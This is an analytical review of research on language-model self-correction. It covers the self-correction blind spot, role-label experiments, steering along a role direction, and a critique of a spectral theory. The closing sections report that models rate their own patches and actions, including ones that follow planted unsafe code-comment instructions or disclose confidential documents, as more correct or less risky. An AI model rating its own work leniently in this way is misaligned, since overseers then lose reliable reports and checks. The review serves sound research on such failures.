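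Users can switch Qwen3's thinking mode on or off, so the two modes can be compared without changing the weights. Qwen3 32B corrected an average of 4.5% of internal errors across the three datasets with thinking off, and 89.4% with thinking on. The model had the necessary knowledge in both modes, but with thinking off it almost never applied that knowledge to text in its own turn.

DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model still had a large blind spot, 49%, on the easiest questions, where it corrected 90.6% of external errors and 46.2% of internal ones. A model with no blind spot can also be a poor reviewer. On PRM800K-SC, the same model had almost no blind spot but missed about half of the errors of both kinds, correcting 48.9% of internal errors and 49.1% of external ones.

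Tsui thinks these results partly explain why reasoning models score so well in general, since a model that corrects a wrong step won't carry it through to the final answer. If a reasoning model corrects errors equally well under either label, then presenting its work as a user's message won't help by changing the label. A new chat might still help such a model for other reasons, such as a shorter context.

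### What the 64.5% measures

It is tempting to read the blind spot as the advantage of a new chat over an old one. The internal condition, however, is not in-context self-review. Tsui's two conditions differ from both of the reviews a user could ask for:

| Situation | Label on the error | Where the model starts writing | Request to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui's internal condition | the model's | directly after the error, in the same turn | none |
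| Tsui's external condition | the user's | at the start of a new turn | none |
| In-context self-review | the model's | at the start of a new turn | yes |
| Fresh-context review | usually the user's | at the start of a new turn | yes |

In the internal condition, the model continues text that already contains a complete answer, and models usually stop after a complete answer. To correct the error, it has to keep writing and contradict what it has just written. In the external condition, the model has to reply to the user, and a user who writes "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." is more or less asking whether the answer is right. Some of the 64.5% blind spot may come from this difference rather than from the error being the model's own. Tsui's finding that the blind spot fell by 89.3% when "Wait" was added after the error, so that the model had to continue, fits this explanation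 well.

Both kinds of review give the model a new turn and an explicit request. They differ in whether the error is labeled as the assistant's or the user's, and Tsui's design can't show how much of the blind spot would remain if both conditions included the same new turn and request. An experimenter could test this by leaving the error in the assistant's message, adding a user message that asks for a check, and comparing the result with the same request about the same error in a user's message. That comparison would be much closer to the choice a user faces.

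When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its answers to multiple-choice questions in the same conversation, it abandoned about half of the right ones. It readily contradicted its own turn when asked, but it was poor at choosing which answers to change. Tsui didn't test GPT-3.5, so the two results don't conflict, but they make it hard to apply the 64.5% figure to a conversation in which someone has asked for a review.

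Every item in Self-Correction Bench also contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model that objects to everything. A model that was more inclined to disagree with any text from a user, right or wrong, would have a large blind spot by Tsui's formula. In a fresh session, it would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To distinguish this tendency from better judgment, an experimenter would also have to put correct solutions in both the user's message and the model's own output, and count how many the model changes to wrong ones in each case.

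A model that knows that 1 + 1 is 2 would almost never write 3, so injecting such an error in the internal condition also puts the model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself. The first version of the paper acknowledges that the injected errors may not match the ones models make naturally. It is hard to say whether this makes the blind spot look larger or smaller. The model might notice an uncharacteristic error more easily, or the error might lead it to continue just as carelessly.

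The benchmark still convincingly supports Tsui's narrower claim that a model can fail to correct an error it is able to correct. In the internal condition, though, the model is closer to a person who has just finished speaking than to one who has sat down to proofread.

### Errors the models made themselves

For the test on natural errors, Tsui used the tested models' own mistakes from two published collections, one covering mathematical reasoning and the other factual accuracy. Internal accuracy on these errors is zero by construction, so the formula would give 100% for any model that caught even one. Tsui therefore reports only the share that the models caught when the same errors were presented as external, which was between 4.3% and 10.8%.

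A model would catch 4.3% to 10.8% of these natural errors, whereas the same kind of presentation led to the right answer for 62% to 91% of injected errors. The datasets differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the errors were selected. If a model can solve 90 of 100 problems and an experimenter puts an error in all 100 solutions, the model already knows how to solve 90 of the problems it is asked to correct. Its natural errors, including any that a user pastes into a new chat, all come from the other ten.

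When a model still missed an error, it may have lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong, or it may only have needed an explicit request to check or more room to work. The 4.3% to 10.8% is therefore best understood as a lower bound on the share of missed errors that the models could have caught.

The caught errors are also less clear than they look, because they all come from questions the model had already failed once, and a second attempt at such questions will sometimes succeed whatever the label. A model that wavers between two dates for a battle may give the wrong one first and the right one later. To credit the label with the improvement, one would need to know how many errors the model catches on a second attempt when the answers are labeled as its own. The internal rate can't serve as that comparison because it is zero only as a result of the selection.

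The selection also leaves out errors that models catch by themselves. If a model notices a slip halfway through a solution and goes on to reach the right answer, the slip never enters the sample. The zero therefore can't be used to estimate how often models correct their natural errors while writing.

The natural errors are still the better guide for someone checking real work. They suggest that showing a model its own mistake as if it came from a user, without asking for a check, leads it to correct a small share of the mistakes it had missed. Asking it to check may well lead it to correct more.

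### Related tests and newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated Tsui's experiment with the same items. In the most closely related experiments, giving a model's own text a different role label also led to more corrections. Several other works from 2026 address the same question, but they change different things.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) tests models that use tools, such as software for looking up data. Its benchmark contains 968 annotated dialogues covering ten domains and 88 software interfaces, with errors from both the user and the assistant. In one task, models diagnose errors in other parties' dialogues. In the other, they detect and repair their own earlier mistakes in using a tool. The 12 models tested, some closed and some open, reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse at the second task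 than at the first.

This agrees with Tsui's result and extends it to a practical setting. It isn't a replication, because the user's and the assistant's errors in such a dialogue may differ, and the assistant's may be harder to spot. The drop between the tasks is closer to the comparison this section asks about, since one task involves someone else's dialogue and the other the model's own. But the second task also requires a repair, so the models may have done worse partly because they had more to do.

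*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey, 2026) reports a contrary result for four models revising work under genuine authorship, on instructions whose fulfilment can be verified. A model could show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own work, without failing to correct that work in mid-answer, and vice versa. But Tsui's internal condition lacks both genuine authorship and an actual revision, so Guey's result is another reason for caution about extending the blind spot to review.

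*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from Tsui's 64.5% and offers a theoretical account of why generating a token should suppress a model's ability to detect the error in it. Tsui's main experiments can't show that generation has this effect, because the experimenter inserted the errors and the tested models never generated them. Whatever causes the blind spot in those experiments must work on text that the model has only read, labeled as its own.

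There seem to be no published blind-spot figures for the models of late 2025 and 2026. Tsui's paper uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only to judge other models' answers. His results for reasoning models suggest that newer models, which are often trained in a similar way, would show a small effect or none. The original method no longer works for Claude models newer than 4.5 because Anthropic doesn't accept prefills for them.

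## Why does it matter whose words the error appears in?

Song expected fresh-context review to avoid the blind spot because a new session presents the work as external input, but did not measure whether it does. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing evidence in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They changed the role label on a wrong claim and, unlike Tsui, asked the model to check its reasoning in every condition. Changing the label made most models far more likely to point out the error, but not clearly more likely to reach the right answer.

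### One wrong claim under several labels

The models in this study worked as agents, solving a problem over several turns and writing their intermediate reasoning in blocks marked as thoughts. Chen and colleagues added a thought with a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, to a correct piece of this reasoning. They then let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems where it did not correct the claim.

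In the baseline condition, the user then asked the model to audit its reasoning, name any intermediate result that looked wrong and correct it before answering. The other four conditions used the same request but first repeated the claim under a new label. In three of them, the copy appeared in a user message, as a calculator's output, or in a system message tagged as memory. The fourth used a user message with "Wait," before the claim. The original claim stayed in the model's thoughts in every condition.

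A judge model classified each reply by whether it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows the share that did, for three models on 30 arithmetic problems each.

| Model | Own thought only | User message | User message with "Wait," | Calculator output | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
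| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The full study covers 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In ten of them, at least one new label produced a statistically significant gain, and nine still showed one after correction for multiple comparisons. The best gain in each of the ten ranged from 23 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to 93, for Llama 3.3 70B on logic puzzles. Llama rejected none of the 30 claims when they appeared in its own thoughts, but 28 when they appeared in a user message.

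The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B gained little because it already rejected 23 of the 30 claims in the baseline condition. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every claim under every label in a smaller test of 57 replies. Both results fit Tsui's finding that reasoning models show little or no blind spot. Qwen3 30B, also with reasoning on, is a partial exception. It rejected 53% of the claims in the baseline condition and 83% in system memory, but only 50% in a plain user message. Work pasted into a new chat gets the user label, which did not raise this model's rejection rate.

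Llama 3.3 70B rejected only one of the 30 arithmetic claims labelled as calculator output, possibly because calculators are usually right about arithmetic. An external label therefore isn't always enough to get a model to reject a claim. Chen and colleagues suggest that models most readily rebut a claim when it appears under a label where that kind of claim would be expected. This would explain why a plain user message worked best on the generated logic puzzles, but they did not test this hypothesis.

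### Right answers without a word about the error

The judge gave no credit to a model that recalculated and reached the right answer without saying the claim was wrong, which happened often. In the baseline condition, Llama 3.3 70B never openly rejected the wrong claim but answered 21 of 30 problems correctly. Qwen2.5 72B rejected the claim on five problems and answered 23 correctly.

The new labels barely changed these final scores. With the claim in a user message, each model answered three more problems correctly. With the claim in system memory, Llama 3.3 70B answered four fewer correctly. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 30 problems, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

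Tsui scored final answers, so these figures are the better comparison with the blind spot. They suggest that models, when asked to check, can recover from many errors still labeled as their own. However, the correct reasoning before the inserted claim was still in the context, which may have made recovery easier than in Tsui's experiments.

The new label may not help someone who only wants the right answer, but it is more useful to someone who wants a list of faults. If a reviewer silently works out the correct total, the user still doesn't know that line 12 of the original is wrong.

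The same difference appears with a method called Chain-of-Verification, in which the model plans questions about its intermediate values, answers each one in a fresh context, and then completes the audit with those answers in view. With this method, GPT-4.1 openly rejected the wrong claim in 35% of replies, down from 82% with the audit request alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to replies that broke up into separate checks and never named the faulty claim. Their result for this model comes from only about 17 problems.

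### Pointing at the claim

Showing a claim again also tells the model where to look. In the baseline condition, the model had to search all its reasoning, while in the other conditions the experimenters had already picked out the one wrong claim. A fresh reviewer gets no such hint, because nobody yet knows where the errors are.

Chen and colleagues built what they call a ladder to separate the hint from the label. They repeated the claim to Qwen2.5 72B inside wrappers that set it apart without giving it a new role. In other controls, they repeated the claim in the model's own thoughts, or kept the system label and changed the tag.

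| How the claim appeared the second time | Claims openly rejected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Not repeated | 5 |
| In another of the model's thoughts | 7 |
| In square brackets, no new role | 10 |
| After the word "NOTE", no new role | 11 |
| Between meaningless XML tags, no new role | 12 |
| In a user message | 13 |
| In a system message with a nonsense tag | 9 |
| In a system message tagged as memory | 21 |

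Repetition alone had little effect, and a visible boundary had somewhat more. Chen and colleagues attribute 23 percentage points of the gain to the boundary and another 30 to the role label, because the model rejected 12 claims with XML tags and 21 with the system memory tag. But with a nonsense tag that carried the same system label, it rejected only nine, fewer than with XML tags and no new role, so most of the 30 points attributed to the role label depended on the word "memory". Chen and colleagues concede in the appendix that the tag's wording accounts for the decisive share, but they still credit the role label in the abstract.

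The plain user message, the condition most like a fresh session, produced one more rejection than the XML tags. When Chen and colleagues reran the baseline in a later batch, rejections rose from five to nine with nothing deliberately changed, so a difference of one is meaningless. For Qwen2.5 72B, moving the claim to a user message had about the same effect as putting it in XML tags. The user label may have a larger effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose rejections rose from zero to 18, but they ran this series of conditions only on Qwen2.5 72B.

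Chen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first version, from June 2026, that the failure to self-correct "is not a cognitive deficit". In the later version, they more cautiously call it largely an artefact of the label. They now think a model has trouble treating a claim in its own thoughts as a separate object that it can name and reject. Their evidence is a test in which they left the claim where it was and warned Qwen2.5 72B, in three different ways, to distrust or recheck its earlier reasoning. For the three warnings, it rejected one, none and seven of the 30 claims, respectively.

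The wording of the user's request also matters. Across five versions of the audit request, the advantage of system memory over the baseline ranged from two problems to 16. It was smallest when the request told the model to point out any wrong value by name. A result from one wording is weak evidence, but it suggests trying a more specific request before changing labels.

### Wrong claims that a model accepts

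Chen and colleagues also tested whether a wrong claim would change Qwen2.5 72B's answers to arithmetic problems it had already solved. When they put the claim in the model's own thoughts, it adopted the claim in its final answer on 25 of 30 problems. When the same claim came from the user, the calculator or system memory, it did so on at most one. This experiment gives better evidence than the audit experiment that a label can affect the answer itself. The two experiments used different problems and requests, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

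Adoption rose from 3.3% to 70% when one sentence in the prompt told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it. An external label therefore doesn't guarantee scrutiny. The experiment covers only single claims, but it would still be sensible not to tell a fresh reviewer that work has already been approved.

Like Tsui's benchmark, the audit experiment includes no correct claims attributed to an external source, so the gains could come from models objecting more readily rather than judging better. Chen and colleagues say the next step is to measure how often models reject correct claims.

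### What models learn from polished answers

These experiments don't show how a model comes to treat its own words differently. Tsui looks for the cause in the example answers used to train models to respond to requests. He counted correction markers such as "Wait" and "However" in public collections of such answers. In five ordinary collections, the median answer contained none, and at least 95% contained no more than one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

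People who write or rate example answers tend to prefer polished ones, so models see few answers that contain a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui argues that models therefore learn to correct a mistake in a question but not one in their own reply. The counts of correction markers fit this account but don't establish it. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers and would contain more of these markers anyway, and "However" has many other uses. Correction markers are also rare across all the ordinary answers, including any that respond to a user's mistake, so their rarity alone doesn't explain why models correct users so readily.

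Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B for two passes over 5,306 short reasoning traces with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, the grade-school maths set, the share of errors the model corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the training probably taught the model a habit of correcting errors rather than the maths it needed.

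Part of that 76.0% comes from the fine-tuned model getting worse at correcting errors in user messages. On GSM8K-SC, it corrected 55.6% of these external errors, down from 65.2%, and a lower external score shrinks the blind spot by definition. The remaining blind spot was 35%, but it would have been 44% if external accuracy had stayed the same. Most of the improvement is still real, because the internal score rose so much.

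The result shows only that adding traces can reduce the blind spot in one small model. Tsui treats it as causal evidence that the blind spot comes from the composition of the training data. A lack of such traces may have caused the blind spot, but training can also compensate for a problem with some other cause. Training on the traces also led the model to write out more reasoning, and the traces may have helped partly by making it less likely to stop right after an answer.

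### One added word

Several reasoning models often begin with "Wait" when they continue from an error in their own turn. Tsui therefore added "Wait" after the error in the turns of the 14 non-reasoning models, without further training. The average blind spot fell by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the maths sets.

| Text after the error | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
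|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Nothing, with the error in a user message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

All three words prevent the model from ending its turn immediately, which probably accounts for part of the gain. It can't account for all of it, because "Wait" did 18 points better than "But" on GSM8K-SC. Each word also hints at a contrast or a change of mind. Tsui doesn't report results for a neutral continuation such as "Also", which would help separate the two effects. He also didn't test adding "Wait" after correct answers, where it might lead a model to change them to wrong ones.

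In some models, adding the single word "Wait," improved scores nearly as much as reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% across the three sets without the word and 90.2% with it, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8%. Most people can't use Tsui's method in an ordinary chat, because it requires adding text to the model's own unfinished turn. Putting "Wait," in a user message is a different intervention, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment it did no better than the plain message on any of the three models in the table above.

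### Steering along the role direction

Tsui also looked for the role label inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which the layers of the network update one after another. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they can read it or change it while the model works. The experiment had four steps:

1. Tsui gave a model the same errors in its own turn and in a user message, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each error.
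2. He subtracted the external list from the internal one for every item and averaged the differences: *d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*<sub>internal</sub> − *h*<sub>external</sub>). Because the wording is identical in each pair, the average mostly reflects the change of role. He calls *d* the conversational-role direction.
3. He gave the model errors in its own turn again, and at the last token of the error, in layer 13, subtracted a multiple of *d*. This pushed the model's internal state towards the one it has when the user makes the error.
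4. As controls, he pushed in the reverse direction, and in a random direction by the same amount.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the following results on GSM8K-SC. Without steering, its accuracy was 0.019 for internal errors and 0.652 for external ones.

| Multiple of *d* | Towards the external role | Reverse direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
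| 3 | 0.258 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.314 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

The random push had almost no effect, so the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. The reverse push removed what little correction there was. At best, steering closed a little under half of the gap between internal and external errors.

The same direction worked on other errors. On PRM800K-SC, whose errors a language model made without being prompted to, a push of 3 raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 0.020 to 0.134, compared with 0.181 for external errors. Tsui had computed the direction only from GSM8K-SC, so it can't just encode the content of the PRM800K-SC problems. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 0.190 to 0.608 at the strongest push, though the reverse push also raised it, to 0.276. On the trivial questions, this model's blind spot was so small that steering and the controls gave similar results.

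A push of 1 moves the model's state by the average difference between the two roles, but it raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC only from 0.019 to 0.034. Any larger push overshoots the state that a real user message produces at that point. The role label presumably acts through many tokens and layers, so a strong push at one of them can reproduce only part of its effect. The experiment shows that *d* can influence correction, but because larger pushes overshoot, it is hard to say how much of the normal blind spot depends on *d*.

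The meaning of *d* is also uncertain, because Tsui's design changes the label and the turn together. Under the strongest push, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes wrote the header for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user. So *d* may partly represent the end of one turn and the start of a reply. In-context self-review already gives the model a new turn, so it might provide some of the same benefit without changing the label.

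Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for a marker of the model's own role in a wider range of models. They placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the internal representations. In 13 of 25 open models, the representation of the assistant version was clearly distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify, when asked, which messages carried their own label. Replacing the representations' values along eight directions per layer removed this ability in every configuration the researchers edited.

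The other 12 models failed the test, but they might still have a role direction like Tsui's. The test is stricter than comparing one role with another, because the model's own message must differ from user and system messages more than those differ from each other. The text didn't have to be the model's own writing, so the marker depends on the label rather than on who wrote the text. The edited models did simple tasks, such as multiplying two numbers, equally well under every label, with at least 93% of answers correct. Li and colleagues did not test error correction, but their result is consistent with the idea that a label changes how a model uses a text without changing what it can work out.

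### Why "Wait" seems to work differently

"Wait" raised accuracy on PRM800K-SC from 2.0% to 19.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 14.1% to 44.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. If it did this by making the model treat its own error as a user's, it should also move the residual stream along the role direction. Tsui measured this shift in layer 13, on a scale where 1 is the full average difference between the roles. The shift towards the external role was 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. A push of 1 barely helped Llama, so a shift of 0.09 can't explain much of its gain.

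He concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms can start a correction, and suggests that models learn to associate "Wait" with second thoughts during pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses a large amount of general text. The measurement comes from one layer of two small models, so "Wait" could still affect how other layers represent roles.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) supports the suggestion about pre-training. Its experiments gave models at successive stages of pre-training a piece of reasoning with deliberate errors, followed by "Wait,". Sometimes a model then reflected openly on the error and sometimes it simply carried on. Its accuracy was a weighted average of the two cases:

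accuracy with "Wait," = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Here *r* is the rate of open reflection, *a* is the accuracy when the added text explicitly admits a mistake, and *b* is the accuracy when the model continues without open reflection. Suppose *a* is 70%, *b* is 20% and the model reflects 60% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. "Wait" helps by making reflection more likely, and the rate of reflection rose during pre-training. Models normally learn chat roles after pre-training, so this effect of "Wait" probably doesn't depend on those roles.

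### A spectral theory of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. Let *h*<sub>*t*</sub> be the state at token *t*, and let *J*<sub>*t*</sub> be the matrix that describes how a small change in the previous state alters *h*<sub>*t*</sub>. Multiplying these matrices over *T* tokens gives *F*, which maps a disturbance at the start to the resulting disturbance at the end.

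The theory depends on the spectral radius ρ of the matrix *F*, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying *F* repeatedly eventually shrinks any disturbance to nothing if ρ is below 1, but at least one kind of disturbance keeps growing if ρ is above 1. The main assumptions are that no single step amplifies a disturbance without limit, that each state equals the previous one plus an update, and that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once.

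Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They argue that an internal error then persists and makes the model at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance fades and the model can notice and revise the error. They say an external error enters the prompt as fixed text, so the model can judge it without distorted confidence.

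The mathematics supports only the general statement about repeated multiplication, which is standard linear algebra. The assumption about states doesn't describe a transformer, the kind of network in these models. A transformer adds updates to a token's state from layer to layer, and later tokens draw on earlier ones through a separate mechanism called attention. The proof also doesn't show that a persistent disturbance is hard to detect, and a growing error could just as well become easier to notice.

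The distinction between internal and external errors doesn't fit Tsui's experiments either. Tsui inserted both kinds as fixed text, so by the proof's argument the models should have judged them equally well.

A further theorem concerns words such as "Wait". It gives each added word a sensitivity κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the model's state, and states that the word triggers correction only if

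κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The proof derives the opposite inequality, that κ must be *smaller* than this value, and then reverses it without a valid reason. In their test, Petrova and Vejsiu estimate κ for "Wait" at 0.243 and compare it with the threshold for ρ = 0.95, which is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026. But by their own main theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to correct. When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so any word should work. The formula therefore can't explain why "Wait" does better than "But".

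The theory also claims that reinforcement learning can install self-correction while fine-tuning on error-free examples can't. In the theory, self-correction requires a certain matrix to have a norm, a measure of its size, below 1. In the proof, this matrix is zero under such fine-tuning and its norm is treated as undefined, but the norm of a zero matrix is zero, which meets the requirement. Tsui's 5,306 traces contained corrections, so they don't contradict the theorem as worded, but they show that a model can learn to self-correct without reinforcement learning. Petrova and Vejsiu also say they recover Li's Error Depth Hypothesis, which they take to mean that errors at middle depth are the easiest to correct. Li instead proposed that stronger models make deeper errors, which resist correction.

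Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ for four language models. The two non-reasoning models had values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while the two reasoning models had values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. They report that the theory matches measured rates to within 3.2%, but the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, and the predicted rates come from a line fitted to the data. Their main results also include a blind spot of 64.5% without intervention and 6.9% with "Wait". Both figures match Tsui's averages for his 14 models, a largely different set, but the four models' separate rates average about 36%. The separation by ρ would be interesting if another group reproduced it, but with two models of each kind, any quantity that differs between reasoning and non-reasoning models would separate them just as well.

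## Does a model rate its own actions more leniently in the conversation where it took them?

People often want a verdict from a reviewer rather than a correction, such as whether to merge a patch (a set of changes to existing code) or how risky it is to let an agent send an email. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to rate their own actions as more correct or less risky when the actions appeared as their own earlier turns than when they appeared in a new conversation. In the main coding test, the reviewer was also worse at telling working patches from broken ones when the patch appeared as its own earlier turn.

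Self-attribution bias is their name for this leniency. The action stays the same, and only its place in the context changes.

### The same patch in two places

The coding test uses SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, each with tests that a correct patch must pass. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a Llama 70B model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. A model received the problem and the relevant files, wrote a patch, and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The tests then showed whether the patch worked.

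| Format | Where the patch appears | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| New context | in a user message, with no author named | rate this proposed patch |
| Previous turn | in the model's own earlier turn | rate the patch above |
| Same turn | in the turn the model is still writing | write a patch, then rate it |

The new-context and previous-turn formats are close to the choice a user has between fresh-context review and in-context self-review. In both, the model starts a new turn with an explicit request to judge the work, which Tsui's internal condition lacked. The new context also contained the problem that the patch addressed, and the researchers removed the reasoning traces. So of the five factors that usually change together when a user opens a new chat, mainly the role label and the authorship it implies differ between these two formats.

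Other tests measured risk. In one, the researchers planted unsafe instructions in code comments, kept the patches that followed them, and asked the model to rate each patch's security risk or decide whether to approve it. In others, the model worked on simulated computer tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious email or confidential documents. The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, all from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They include Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so the results don't cover 2026 models.

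### How far the ratings moved

The average shift in correctness ratings was zero for some combinations of author and reviewer and more than two points out of ten for others. In one of the tests with unsafe patches, a model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models forced to click a phishing link also rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but at 0 when it had disclosed the document itself. Such reversals were uncommon, but they happened five to ten times as often as reversals in the other direction.

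Leniency would do little harm if it raised every rating equally. Suppose a reviewer in a fresh context gives broken patches a 3 or 4 and working ones a 7 or 8, and the user merges anything that scores at least 6. If reviewing in the conversation where the model wrote the patches adds two points to every rating, the user can raise the threshold to 8 and make the same decisions. But if it adds four points to the broken patches and none to the working ones, both kinds score 7 or 8, and no threshold can separate them.

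Khullar and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5.

| Format | AUROC for the model's own patches | Wrong order, per 100 pairs |
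|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

The AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. Part of that difference may come from the scale's upper limit, since a working patch that already scores 9 has little room to rise. The cause makes no difference to the user, because the reviewer still ranks more broken patches above working ones.

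The 0.99 is surprisingly high. The model had just written the broken patches, apparently without noticing what was wrong, yet in a new context it could tell almost all of them from the working ones without running any tests. That is hard to reconcile with the 4.3% to 10.8% of natural errors that models caught in Tsui's experiment, even considering that Tsui didn't ask them to check. A reader of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, noted that most models rated GPT-5's patches no higher than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the problems were very easy or the ratings mostly noise.

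An AUROC compares patches within one set, so it could still be high. The three figures come from a single reviewing model, identified as GPT-5 in the paper's chart caption but as Claude Sonnet 4 in its text. The drop from 0.99 to 0.92 is good evidence that the old conversation made that model a worse judge of these patches. A fresh reviewer shouldn't be expected to reach 0.99 on other code.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of a patch, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In Tsui's experiments, reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Together, these results suggest that a model can be good at correcting errors in its own turn and still rate its own work too generously.

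### Work the model has just written

The bias was strongest when the rating model had written the work itself, which Khullar and colleagues call the on-policy case. In the off-policy case, they put someone else's work in the model's turn. In the coding test, off-policy patches gave an AUROC of 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, so placing them in the model's turn did no measurable harm.

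It is unclear which model was the reviewer in this comparison. If the caption is right, GPT-5 did the on-policy ratings and Claude Sonnet 4 did the off-policy ones, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.99 might come partly from the change of reviewer. Experiments in which many models rated their own patches and one another's provide better evidence. Ratings of both correctness and risk shifted most when a model reviewed its own code. The same pattern appeared for short stories about ethical dilemmas.

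The bias also appeared in the phishing scenarios, which were off-policy because the researchers chose the actions. When the researchers presented fixed essays as a model's own, three of ten models rated them as less harmful on average, by at most 0.74 points. The other seven rated them as more harmful, by 2.42 points in the case of Gemma 3 27B. The paper's text describes favourable shifts as more common for essays, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

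This makes experiments that inject errors, such as those by Tsui and by Chen, Su and colleagues, harder to interpret. An experimenter who used injected errors to study ratings might find that a reviewer does equally well in both contexts and conclude that a new chat brings no benefit. But the same reviewer could still rate its own work leniently, so injected errors may understate the advantage of a new context for ratings. This may not be true of corrections, since Tsui found a large difference between the two contexts even though he had injected all the errors.

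An experimenter can have the model write a patch, then compare its ratings of that patch in the conversation where it wrote the patch and in a fresh one. The quality of the patch can't explain any difference, because the patch is identical in both. Natural errors cause less trouble here than in tests of correction, because the model rates every patch, good or bad. The experimenter still needs an independent way to tell which patches work, such as SWE-bench's tests.

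Some models can also tell that text in their turn isn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as a preference for independent games over blockbusters. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written its earlier text, it disowned 9% to 35% of the inserted passages, depending on the insertion method, and none of its own. Models also often returned to their usual preference without saying anything was wrong with the text.

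*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers a possible explanation of why it matters both who wrote a text and where it appears in the conversation. It measures the entropy of a model's output, which is low when the model strongly favours a few next tokens and high when it spreads its predictions over many. A model trained for chat had lower entropy after reading its own text than after reading other models' text, and putting the text in the assistant's turn lowered it further. The base model, without chat training, showed almost no difference for its own text and only a modest one when the text was in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues likewise found the largest shifts when a model's own text was in its own turn. But a model can be confident about its next word and still give a patch a low rating, so the link to leniency remains a guess.

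### When the user says who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model in a new conversation that it had written an insecure patch had little effect on its risk rating. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. For any given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. The same patches got much lower risk ratings when they appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

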